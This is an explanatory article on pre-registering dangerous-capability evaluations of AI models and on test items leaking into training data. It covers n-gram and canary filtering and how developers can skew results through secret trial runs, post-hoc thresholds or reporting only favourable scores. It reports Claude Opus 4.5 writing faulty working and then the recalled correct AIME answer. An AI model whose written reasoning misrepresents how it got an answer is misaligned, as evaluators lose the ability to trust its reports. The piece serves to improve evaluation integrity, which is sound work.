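# Pre-registered AI capability evaluations when test items may be in the training data

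## Capability tests, advance plans and how test items reach training data

Developers of large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as giving useful advice on biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Some developers also publish in advance how they will run the test and which result they will treat as alarming. If the test questions are public, they may be in the model's training data, perhaps with the answers, and publishing a plan in advance does not change that.

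Suppose a developer announces that it will run a public multiple-choice biology test on its next model and treat any score above 65% as a sign of danger. It names the test, the number of attempts and the scoring rule in advance, and keeps to all three. The model scores 71%. But the questions and answer key have been on the web for two years, and the developer trained the model largely on text from the web. Readers cannot tell how much of the score comes from knowledge of biology and how much from recall of the answer key. Keeping to the plan does not resolve this, because the plan does not affect which web pages went into the training data.

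xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, came close to this arrangement in a draft risk management framework of February 2025. The draft listed the biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge) with 65% as an example of a possible threshold. The figure was a placeholder, and xAI left the choice of tests and levels to a later version. That later version, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, used a different criterion for deployment: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures how often a model refuses, which is a separate matter from what it knows.

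### From a score to a decision

A test consists of items, each of which is a question or task with its answer key or scoring rule. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers use tests to make decisions. The developer works out how a model could cause harm and designs proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones. It then tries to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release or halting training until it has dealt with the risk. This procedure relies on the often unstated assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on the proxy tasks.

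The action depends on a threshold, the result at which a developer has said it will treat the capability as present. Companies also use "threshold" for the capability itself, which they describe in words. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and these policies commonly include thresholds of this second kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. That wording contains no percentage, so someone has to decide which score on which test amounts to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which lists this translation among the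 hardest parts of the work.

Developers often base the number on human performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a warning line for hazardous biological knowledge that combines several measures, including an expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a fill-in-the-blank template for developers, names two tests of laboratory protocols, LAB-Bench ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. A model counts as below the threshold only if it scores under the line on every listed test, and the template sets the lines well under human expert performance as a precaution. A developer can also compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer considers its risk acceptable too.

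A rule-out claim says that a model is below a threshold, which can justify releasing it without extra safeguards. OpenAI, for example, presents its biology and cyber tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out "Critical", the level above High. A score is only one input to the decision. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a small gain on a benchmark means more when a model is near a threshold than when it is far from one. Near a threshold, a few points that come from something other than ability can change the conclusion.

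Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power to bring out a model's best performance. A model that refuses dangerous questions may score close to zero on a test it could easily answer, and a determined user may get around the refusals. Developers therefore keep copies with fewer safety restrictions for testing only, and sometimes train them further on the capability of concern. They also give the model tools and more computation for reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart treat adequate elicitation as an assumption that the developer must justify separately from the choice of proxy tasks, since weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable.

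### Where items enter the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection drawn mainly from the web. The developer then trains it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets: questions with good answers (fine-tuning), tasks that are scored automatically, and often text written by another model. Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages.

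Test items reach training data most simply when researchers put a test in a public repository and a crawler downloads the questions along with the answer key. Blocking the original address does not solve this. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people quickly copy new tests into other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets.

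Individual test items also spread online separately from the tests they belong to. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for the questions of 24 widely used tests and traced where some of the matches came from. Blogs and papers had quoted items as examples. One paper took a question from the school-science test OpenbookQA about what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and reprinted it as a statement with the right answer, a gecko, filled in. Items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had appeared in other tests or online quizzes. In some cases the items were online before they were part of a test. The compilers of the AIME 2024 test, for example, had taken competition problems from the internet, where they remained.

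Solution write-ups and teaching materials are harder to spot, because they can keep the structure of a problem and change all its words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists them alongside fine-tuning sets that contain test-like questions and answers, and practitioners who include test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Practitioners presumably have little reason to do this with a weapons test, where a high score brings restrictions, but its items can reach training data by accident as easily as those of any other public test. Translation is another accidental route. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, notes that a model may recover the answer to a translated item if its training data contains the English original, even when the translated test is absent.

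Some routes run through other models or through testing itself. In distillation a developer trains one model on another's outputs, so items that reached the first model can reach the second inside its answers. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that even tests behind an access gate can get in this way. Evaluators can give items away too. *TRUCE* cites a review in which 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers ran their tests through a channel that did not guarantee that conversations would stay out of training. The review put the total at about 4.7 million samples from 263 tests. Elicitation adds a late opportunity: if evaluators fine-tune a test-only copy on public biology questions, some of those questions may be the test's own. (A model with web access can also find items or answers during the test. That is run-time leakage, and it requires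 no exposure in training.)

### Grades of exposure

An exposed item is a test item that appeared in the model's training data, in its original wording or a close variant, with or without its answer. Contamination is the presence of exposed items in a test, and score inflation is the part of a score due to contamination. How much a model could learn about an item from its training data depends on exactly what the data contained. Suppose a harmless biology test contains this item: "Four bowls of the same yeast dough stand for an hour at 5, 20, 35 and 70 °C. Which rises most?" The correct answer is 35 °C.

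| Grade | What the training data contain | Exposed item? |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | A forum post with the question and the four temperatures, and no reply | Yes |
| Question with answer | A copy of the test file, or a solutions page that prints the question and then "35 °C" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | A quiz page, perhaps in Spanish: "A baker leaves equal lumps of dough in a fridge, on a worktop, in a warm cupboard and in a hot oven. Which grows most?" | Yes |
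| Same source material | The school handout from which the author wrote the item, with the results of the dough experiment but no question | No |

These grades can combine. A model's training data may include the question alone in the forum post and the result in the handout. The model then has everything it needs, even though no single page gives both the question and its answer.

Web text that contains the wording of a test question usually contains the answer too. Across three collections, Xu and colleagues found the question and the correct answer in the test's own format for 58% to 83% of the items they classed as contaminated. For 11% to 30%, they found the question without its answer, and for a further 2% to 6%, the answer appeared in ordinary prose. A language model sorted the items. The search caught only exact wording, so paraphrases and translations are largely missing from these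 figures.

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate a leaked item from leaked source material by asking whether keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure through the Spanish quiz page, which somebody adapted from the item, but not through the handout, which was public before the item existed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a "partial match" grade that covers any text from which one could work out the correct answer. The handout would therefore count, and a thoroughly reworded question with its answer would probably get the same grade. As a result, two published contamination rates for the same test may measure quite different things.

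The usual precautions also don't remove a handout that was already on the web. Held-out items, which the test's owner keeps from the public and from the people and pipelines that train the model, are safe from the first three grades as long as they stay secret. Fresh items, which somebody writes after the model's training data were fixed, are also safe from those grades in principle. Whether the handout needs removing depends on the claim. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the capability claimed. If the claim is that the model knows how yeast behaves, reading a handout is an ordinary way to learn that. If the claim is that the model can predict the outcome of an experiment it has never read about, the handout contaminates the item.

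Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the biology test ProtocolQA in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In this test, models must spot errors deliberately added to public laboratory protocols. A model whose training data included the correct protocol might find the error by comparison, with little troubleshooting skill. Epoch AI adds that an attacker could look up the correct protocol too, so it is unclear what the test measures.

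### Three separate questions

Epoch AI's doubt would remain even if ProtocolQA had never leaked. People who argue over test results often treat three separate questions as one: whether the developer fixed the plan in advance, whether the test items were in the model's training data, and whether the score measures the capability. A good answer to one does not answer the other two.

Epoch AI criticizes WMDP for covering generally hazardous knowledge in the manner of a textbook, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test targets the tacit laboratory knowledge that someone creating a pathogen would need. New WMDP-style questions would still test textbook knowledge, even if they were kept secret. Barnett and Thiergart say that a proxy task can support a rule-out claim only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the harm, a low score is weak evidence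 of safety, even when none of the test items were in the training data. Unseen items can also overstate a model's ability. Angulo and colleagues describe new questions that follow such a familiar pattern that a model can answer them without the reasoning they were supposed to require.

Developers' own documents seem to be weakest on whether the test items were in the training data. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read twelve system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a model, and check what information each gave about its first capability score. For that score, all twelve gave some information about elicitation, though none gave enough to count as a full report, and none gave any about whether the test items had leaked into the training data. The audit looked at only one score per card, so a card may well discuss contamination elsewhere.

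Keeping test items secret does not stop a developer from changing its plan after seeing the results. A developer could write new items, show them to nobody, run the test, see a score of 71%, and only then set the danger threshold at 75%. The threshold would be worthless as a commitment even though the items were not in the training data. Pre-registration prevents this by requiring the developer to file a time-stamped plan of the test and its analysis before the results exist, but it does not keep test items out of the training data. The developer in the March case could have pre-registered perfectly and would still have used a test whose answer key was two years old and could have been in the model's training data.

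## What a pre-registration fixes, and when it must be made

A developer that pre-registers a dangerous-capability evaluation writes down the claim it will test, the items, the elicitation, the scoring, the exclusions and the decision rule. It files the document with a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and can keep the document private for a time. The developer then runs the test and publishes the result along with every departure from the plan.

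Each entry in a pre-registration fixes a choice that the developer could otherwise make after seeing the scores. The developer specifies the test, its version and the exact questions, so that it cannot later drop a section with an awkward result. It also specifies the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget it will use to elicit the model's capabilities. It states the scoring rule, including, for example, whether a question counts as solved when the model gets it right once in five attempts.

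Exclusions can decide the outcome of an evaluation. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions and a threshold of 65%. The model refuses 50 questions and answers 105 of the other 150 correctly. If the developer drops the refusals, the model scores 70%, which is above the threshold. If the developer counts them as wrong answers, the model scores 52.5%, which is below it.

The decision rule can matter as much. A score of 62% with a standard error of 3.5 points is below the 65% threshold, but its 95% confidence interval reaches almost 69%. A developer can make a rule-out claim if its rule compares only the score with the threshold, but not if the rule requires the whole interval to be below it. Either rule is defensible, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the 62% has an obvious reason to prefer the lenient one.

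*PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI tests, accepts any deviation from the plan that the evaluators can explain clearly. If a developer discovers halfway through a run that six questions have two correct answers, it can leave them out, as long as it discloses that it did so after the run began. Ideally, it reports the score with and without them.

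### How far selective reporting can move a result

Selective reporting means running several analyses and publishing only the one with the preferred result. Scientists have mostly worried that it produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher tests for an effect that does not exist. At the usual 5% significance level, each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 11 independent analyses, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, and the researcher can publish that result alone.

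A developer testing for a dangerous capability usually hopes for a low score, and can get one by chance. On a test of about 170 questions, a score of roughly 70% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Suppose the developer tries ten equally good configurations (different prompts, settings or answer formats) with independent errors. The lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so reporting only that score understates the true value by about 5.4 points on average.

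Variation in scores between runs can reverse a decision. If the true score is 68% and the threshold is 65%, a single run with a fixed configuration falls below the threshold about 20% of the time, but at least one of ten runs does so about 89% of the time. A developer that has registered one configuration is limited to the 20% chance.

In some real cases the understatement will be smaller than in this calculation, and in others larger. Ten configurations run on the same questions share some of their error, and with a correlation of 0.5 the understatement shrinks to about 3.8 points. But configurations are rarely equally good, and a clumsy prompt or a tight limit on reasoning can lower a model's score far more than bad luck does.

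Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or reverse anchoring by choosing the combination.

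A cautious developer might report the highest of its ten scores instead. This errs on the safe side, but the score is still about 5.4 points too high. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a better remedy, which is common in machine learning. Evaluators tune the elicitation on one set of tasks and take the score from another, so lucky results during tuning do not inflate the reported score.

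### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared heart trials from before and after registration became a requirement. The 55 trials were large tests of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered its outcomes in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all of which had registered their outcomes in advance, 2 (8%) found one.

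Their most telling evidence probably comes from within the registered trials. Twelve of the 25 reported significant benefits on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. Without a declared outcome, the investigators could have presented one of those measures as the main result, and the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not specified a main outcome.

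Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, and no reanalysis of these trials can remove that problem. Comparing a treatment with a working drug makes a benefit harder to show, but Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials did not do this more often. A placebo was used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it should have made positive results more likely. It is more plausible that improvements in ordinary heart care left less room for a new treatment to help, or that the involvement of NHLBI staff, who took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, made a difference. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

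Their figure of 8% also seems low compared with other large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The comparison is loose because the two samples cover different treatments, but it suggests that registration may not explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

Psychologists have tried a stricter format called the Registered Report. Before anyone collects data, the journal sends the plan to reviewers and decides whether to publish the study. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that when the results arrive, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the conclusions are justified, and editors cannot reject the paper because of its findings. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared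 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that the 52-point gap could arise because the format stops researchers from choosing their analysis after the fact, because it stops journals from rejecting disappointing results, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Two other comparisons, summarised in *Preregistration in practice*, counted ordinary pre-registrations together with Registered Reports and found smaller gaps: 64% positive results against 79% in one, and 48% against 66% in the other. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, examined 17 years of a parapsychology journal that had introduced a prototype of the format in the mid-1970s, and found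 what they call circumstantial evidence that the prototype reduced questionable practices.

Registration was consistently associated with fewer positive results in heart research and psychology, though the size of the difference is unclear. Researchers in those fields were hoping for positive results, whereas an AI developer usually hopes for a score below the threshold in a safety evaluation. If registration works the same way there, it should lead to more scores above the threshold, but none of these studies examined such a case.

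### Three possible dates

Pre-registration depends on the researcher committing to a plan before the results exist. This is easy in a heart trial, because nobody can know the outcome before patients have taken the drug. But *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that anyone with access to a finished language model can run an analysis, revise it and run it again at once. A developer may therefore have already run a test before registering the plan for it.

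How much a registration proves therefore depends on what the developer had already built when it lodged the plan.

| The developer registers before it… | What the date proves | What the developer could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| fixes the training data | It chose the test and threshold before it could see any score from this model or check the items against the final dataset | Trained the model towards or away from the named test, or left exposed items in the data |
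| has the final model | It had not run the test on the final model when it chose the plan | Tried the plan on older models and partly trained versions |
| runs the test | The plan is older than the run it reports | Run the test in secret, seen the score, registered, and run it again |

These proofs depend on outsiders being able to date the other event. A model's release date is public, but the dates when a company finished training it or froze a dataset are in the company's own records. "Fixing the training data" also has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

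Very early registration has costs. Nobody can write the best prompts for a model that does not exist yet, so an early plan leaves more open. The plan can also become a route of exposure: if the developer prints the items in a public registration while it is still collecting web text, its crawler may pick them up. (A hash commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, avoids this.)

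The AI Security Institute registers its tests after a model has been trained but before it starts work on that model. It fixes the tasks, the human or model baselines, the scoring, the analysis, the elicitation procedure and the general form of the headline claims, and it drafts the results report in advance. It leaves out the final prompts, tool set-up and settings because its staff can only work those out once they have access to the model. The institute pre-registers largely to save time, since it may have only days or weeks before a release, and it does not describe lodging the plans anywhere public. A developer could divide its plan in the same way, time-stamping the items, scoring and threshold before training ends and the exact elicitation details just before the scored run.

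A developer that registers an evaluation before finalizing the training data can search the data for the named test items and remove them, but the registration's time stamp is not evidence that it did.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues designed a protocol in which researchers register their procedure before the model they will use exists, and tested how well it works. It is meant for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label texts, and then run statistics on the labels. Such a researcher can reword the prompt or change a setting until the labels support the desired finding. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance. Under the protocol, the researcher settles the procedure on existing models and registers it, together with rules for which future models will qualify.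 Only the analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration counts.

Measuring how often this would stop a false result required tasks with known answers. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-generated reviews to be zero and counted a configuration as hacked if it labelled 3% or more as AI-generated. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. A configuration counted as hacked if it picked the later day in 53% or more, because a dishonest researcher could present that result as evidence that a diet had worked.

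They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations differed in prompt wording, worked examples, randomness settings and whether the model saw items singly or in tens. For each configuration that hacked one model, they checked whether it also hacked the next model to be released:

mitigation rate = (hacks that failed on the next model) ÷ (hacks for which a next model exists)

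The rate was 73.9% for the peer reviews (17 of 23, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 72.7% for the food diaries (32 of 44, 95% confidence interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

Fourteen of the 20 models were already out when Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying release after that date was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had hacked GPT-5.4, the model released just before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The researchers disclose a small deviation from their registration in adding GPT-5.4, which had come out too late to be on the registered list of earlier models. The addition did not make the result look stronger, since five configurations had hacked GPT-5.3 Chat, released two days before GPT-5.4, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

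They then tested whether a researcher could get around their protocol. A researcher who registers the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that has hacked the most models so far, still fails at least 60% of the time. When they looked at one company's models at a time, the failure rate stayed at or above 50%, though on few cases. To test a real effect, they resampled the food diaries so that the later day really was lower in more than half the pairs. The effect replicated on the next model about as often as it did in a repeat on the same model. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

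The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would reach the 53% threshold on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. If a hack's success on one model were pure luck, it would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. They note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and report that the protocol held up under a range of other thresholds. Most of these hacks may have been lucky scores with little real bias behind them. That still supports the protocol, since its main purpose is to discard lucky scores.

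None of this helps with contamination. The protocol works because a lucky configuration usually stops working on the next model, but an answer key on the web can also be in the next model's training data. Developers train successive models on much of the same text, and a given page has had more time to enter a later model's training data. The peer reviews and food diaries in the experiment came from public datasets, and the protocol doesn't require the new model to have been trained without them.

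A developer that registers an evaluation of its next model also decides what goes into that model, which an outside researcher cannot influence. The developer can also practise on partly trained versions, which are presumably much more like the final model than one company's releases are like each other.

Evaluators need separate safeguards against altered predictions and memorized answers. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, combined locked pre-registrations with questions about invented physics, such as a world in which force is mass times velocity. The registration guards against changes to the predictions after the fact, and the invented laws make it unlikely that a model can recite a textbook answer.

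### PREP-Eval

Thomas and colleagues wrote for researchers with a statistical claim to test. Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval (the Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations) for anyone who tests an AI system, and small teams in particular. It has six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: why the team is running the test, what it will measure and what resources it has.
2. Evaluation design: which methods it will use, and how it will analyse the data.
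3. Project plan: timeline, resources and outputs, followed by the pre-registration.
4. Data collection: set-up and pilot runs, then the full run.
5. Data analysis: the planned analysis, then checks on uncertainty and odd results.
6. Conclusions and review: findings, lessons and the final report.

The team registers at the end of phase 3 and again at the end of phase 6, when it files the report and explains every deviation. Anyone with access to both documents can compare them. The team may keep the registration private or show it only to a trusted third party, which matters when details of the test could help an attacker.

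PREP-Eval puts pilot runs in phase 4, after registration. Teams often find broken questions or confusing prompts during a pilot, and this order means they fix them in a plan that already has a dated original. If the pilot came first, the registered plan would already include the fixes, and readers wouldn't know what had prompted them.

Carro and colleagues do not cover in detail how to get from a result to a release decision, so a developer using their protocol for dangerous-capability evaluations has to add its own threshold and decision rule. They also advise against using the protocol under very short timelines, which are common in the weeks before a release. The AI Security Institute addresses this problem by planning before the model arrives.

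### Secret trial runs, vague plans and poor tests

A time stamp does not show what happened before registration, so a developer can run the test in secret, set its threshold after seeing the score, then register and run the test again. The record would look perfect to a reader. Horton and colleagues doubt that registration does much good when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a convenient result, so commitment is more necessary. That seems right about honest researchers, who can drift into such a search without noticing, but it does less to answer the worry about dishonest ones.

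She proposes that researchers disclose their trial runs when they register, including how many prompts and models they tried, and attest that data collection has not begun. They can still lie, but the lie will be on record, and colleagues or evidence in logs may contradict it. Carro and colleagues rely on outside feedback. If a reviewer or regulator can demand even a small change to a registered plan, a developer that has secretly finished the test risks having to repeat it. Some registries also try to stop researchers from registering many plans and later showing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues mention that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public.

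These measures make cheating riskier but not impossible. Registering before the final model exists does rule out a secret run on that model, which is the main argument for the earlier date.

Evaluators can also do trial runs openly, using items kept separate from the test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, divided each of eight evaluations into development items and test items. They chose their settings and wrote down their claims using the development items, then scored the test items once. They could therefore do as many trial runs as they liked without affecting the results they would report. The source benchmarks were public, however, so the models may have seen the test items in training.

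Vague plans are a less obvious problem, because a developer can comply with them whatever it does. One example would be a plan to "assess biological risk with leading benchmarks and appropriate elicitation". Thomas and colleagues offer a usable standard for specifying which models qualify: a third party who reads the plan should be able to decide whether any new model does. The same standard would work for items, exclusions and thresholds. If the developer cannot know a detail in advance, it can register a rule for deciding it. In Vaccaro's example, a team will switch to harder questions from a reserve set if the model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

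If a pre-registration specifies only one prompt or setting, critics can object that the choice is arbitrary. A developer can address this by registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining their scores. For a rule-out claim, the natural rule is to take the highest score, with tuning and scoring done on separate items for the reason given earlier.

Critics are mostly right that registration does not improve a poor test. A developer can register an irrelevant test, follow the plan exactly and learn nothing about danger. Some evidence suggests that registered work is better on average. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. They judged the Registered Reports considerably more rigorous and found no difference in novelty.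 But experts review a Registered Report before the work begins, and that review may explain most of the difference in rigor. A developer that only files its plan with a registry gets a time stamp but no review. If it first shows the plan to a biologist or an outside evaluator, that person can object that the answer key has been online for two years while there is still time to choose other questions.

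## Searching the training data for test items

Even after training a model, a developer can search the training data for test items and drop the exposed ones from the test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, did this for a small language model meant for cars and robots. They searched its training data for items from the major tests they used, then compared the model's scores on the original tests with its scores on versions without the matching items.

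### Exact matches and n-grams

The simplest search looks for the exact text of an item. A program puts the item and the training data into the same form, for example by lower-casing everything and collapsing repeated spaces, then checks whether the question appears as one continuous string. A match on a long question is strong evidence of exposure, since two people rarely write the same 60 words independently. But the search misses any copy of the question in which even one word has been changed.

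Most developers therefore look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a large collection of machine-translated training text, credits the GPT-3 family of models with making this standard practice. The paper's program indexes every run of 8 to 13 tokens in the test questions, then searches the training data for the same runs and removes the matching content.

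The share of a test that counts as exposed depends on what counts as a match. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examined a test of translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. For 16 of its 50 samples (32%), the exact German translation was also in the training data. Counting every sample that shared at least 70% of its 8-grams with the training data raised the figure to 50%. Removing the source documents didn't solve the problem, because ancient texts repeat set phrases, and 8 of the 16 translations also occurred in other documents.

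Searching for short n-grams produces false matches. In *SRPO* (2026), an 8-gram search flagged three of the 500 problems in a mathematics test, all because of stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for fine-tuning an open model, reports 11,874 suspected matches with a programming test. These came from generic code for running automated checks, which a single task in the test contained. Someone has to read a sample of the matches before deciding what to delete.

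Longer n-grams cause fewer false alarms, but small edits are more likely to prevent them from matching. An item of 120 tokens contains 101 runs of 20 tokens (120 − 20 + 1). If someone changes every twentieth token (the 20th, the 40th and so on up to the 120th), every run includes a changed token, so none of the 101 matches, although 114 of the 120 tokens are the same.

| Length of run | Runs in a 120-token item | Fewest changed tokens that leave no match |
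|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 113 | 15 |
| 13 tokens | 108 | 9 |
| 20 tokens | 101 | 6 |

Accidental changes are rarely spaced evenly, so a light edit usually leaves a long stretch of the text intact. But someone who rewrites a question in their own words will change far more than six tokens.

### Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5

Developers of the most capable models rarely describe their searches in enough detail for others to assess them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception. The company used three automatic filters and then searched by hand.

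The first filter removed any document that contained exact copies of five or more question-and-answer pairs. Anthropic considers this effective for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers general academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It should work well on copies of a whole test file, but it leaves in documents with fewer than five pairs, such as a blog post that quotes one question with its answer. Xu and colleagues traced some of their matches to that kind of page.

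The second filter was for longer items. Anthropic listed all the 20-grams (runs of 20 tokens) in the training documents and in the tests, and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap with any test. It does not specify what the 40% is a percentage of. Suppose a 5,000-token web page includes a perfect copy of a 120-token item. The copy accounts for 101 of the page's 4,981 runs, or about 2%, so the filter would keep the page if Anthropic measured overlap as a share of the document. If it measured overlap as a share of the item, the filter would drop the page, because all 101 of the item's runs match. Even under the second measure, four well-placed changes to the copy would keep the page in the training data. Three changes leave 41 of the 101 runs (40.6%), just above the limit, and a fourth leaves 21.

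The third filter removed documents containing certain canary strings, unique markers that test makers put in their files. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the tests, including descriptions, questions and answers. Anthropic reports low contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but gives no figures. The tests it names here all measure general knowledge, mathematics or computer skills. In the same card, Anthropic also reports results from part of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes the public laboratory-protocol test ProtocolQA, but it does not say what the search found for that part, which readers concerned about biological risk would want to know.

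Some test material got past all of this, as the model's work on a problem from the 2025 AIME revealed. The AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. In this problem, a subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 is chosen at random. Contestants must find the probability that the least common multiple of the chosen numbers is 2025, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. Of the 32,768 subsets, 27,904 qualify, so the probability is 109/128 and the answer is 237.

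Claude Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 subsets. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. That fraction doesn't simplify, and its numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. In its last line, the model wrote out the sum 27,903 + 32,768 and gave 237 as the result.

Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions, and answers written by other models still in the training data. It explains that filters can miss documents because of formatting differences. This is especially common in mathematics, where one website may write a fraction in typesetting code and another in plain text. With solutions in the training data, recall is by far the most likely explanation for right answers that follow faulty written working, although a model can occasionally produce such answers without recall.

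### Canary strings

The canary most developers know comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Its creators put a unique string of characters in the test files and asked people who discussed the tests to include it. A developer could then delete every document containing the string, without comparing documents to the test questions. Makers of later tests often included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so that a filter for it would also remove their files.

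A canary works only if people copy it along with the questions and the developer then filters out documents that contain it. Somebody who retypes a question on a quiz page has no reason to add the canary. A program that converts files for training may keep the questions but discard the header that contains the canary.

Developers haven't filtered consistently either. Users found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the BIG-bench canary, and later reported the same of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models must have seen the string, but they could have learned it from an article about canaries that contained no test items. A working filter would have removed that article too, so these reports suggest that the filter was either absent or incomplete.

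Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and removes test material by other methods. Google's stated reason is that searching for the questions themselves finds copies whether or not they carry a canary. This is a good reason to search the text but a weak reason to ignore canaries, because a forum thread might explain the trick to a question without quoting it. A text search would miss that thread, but a canary filter would remove it with almost no effort if the people posting had followed BIG-bench's request.

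Claude Opus 4.5 learned the BIG-bench canary even though Anthropic lists it among the strings it filtered out. Nobody outside the company knows how. Some copies may have had a line break or stray character in the middle of the string, so the filter missed them. Anthropic still recommends canaries, and suggests that people also attach one when they publish a model's answers to a test. That would have helped with the AIME, where some of the leftover material was written by models.

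### Reworded and translated items

Exact matching and n-gram matching are designed to find copies that keep most of an item's wording. They are much worse at finding reworded and translated items, which *LogitTrace* (2025) calls implicit contamination.

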